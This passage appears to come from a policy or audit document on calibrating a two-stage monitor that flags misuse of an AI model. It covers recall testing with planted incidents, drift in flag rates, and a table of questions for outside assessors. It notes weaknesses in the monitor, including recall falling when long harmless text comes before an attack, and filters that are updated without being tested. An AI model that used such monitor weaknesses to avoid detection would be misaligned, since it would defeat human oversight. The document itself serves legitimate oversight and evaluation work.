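Stage one's daily flag count is an even more sensitive measure. Chance alone would change a count of 100,000 by only about 300, so a lasting change of 5% means the traffic or the monitor has changed. When Anthropic switched one of its monitors to a version that reasons before it answers, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. A similar jump here would produce a queue of about 670 cases.

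Small changes to the filters need the same care as a new model. Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly updates its second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall. In this plan, the company must run every new filter on the previous month's 300 planted incidents before deploying it.

Longer conversations are a reason to recalibrate even if the system hasn't changed. On one hard set of attacks, the recall of Anthropic's monitor fell from 87% to 63% when testers put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the attack. The last reason to recalibrate is any confirmed incident that doesn't resemble any planted case, especially one that a customer reported and the monitor missed.

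### Questions for an outside assessor

Suppose the company announces that in a year it found no case of its model helping anyone build a biological weapon. If it planted incidents of that kind and confirmed 73% of them, the 95% upper limit is about four cases in the year. If it would actually confirm only 10% of cases involving people who know the system's weak spot, the limit is 30. If cases would come in clusters with a design effect of 11, the limit based on 73% rises from four to 45. An assessor needs enough numbers to tell which of these limits the evidence supports.

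| Question | Number that would answer it | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would have counted as a find? | Known cases that change category under last year's definition | Nobody has recounted |
| How much activity did the monitor read? | Share of records, for each product and log source | 0.2% where the risk is highest |
| How many planted incidents did people confirm? | Confirmed out of planted, from entry to final decision | A figure for the first stage only |
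| What is the monitor worst at? | Lowest share confirmed for any kind of incident, and the result of the best deliberate attack | Near 0%, or nobody has tried |
| Did people read everything in the queue? | Cases left unread | 1,758 out of 2,008 |
| How good are the reviewers? | Real incidents among cases they rejected, from second readings | No second readings |
| What did others report? | Incidents from customers or staff, and how many of those had already reached a reviewer | One out of three |
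| How quickly would a person have known? | Median and longest time from the act to the first human reading | Three months |
| Is the recall figure current? | Changes to the model, monitor or filters since the last injection test | Several, none tested |
| How much independent evidence is there? | Records divided by the design effect | Ten million records, most from one customer |
| What does the silence rule out? | 95% upper limit on incidents per year | No limit given |
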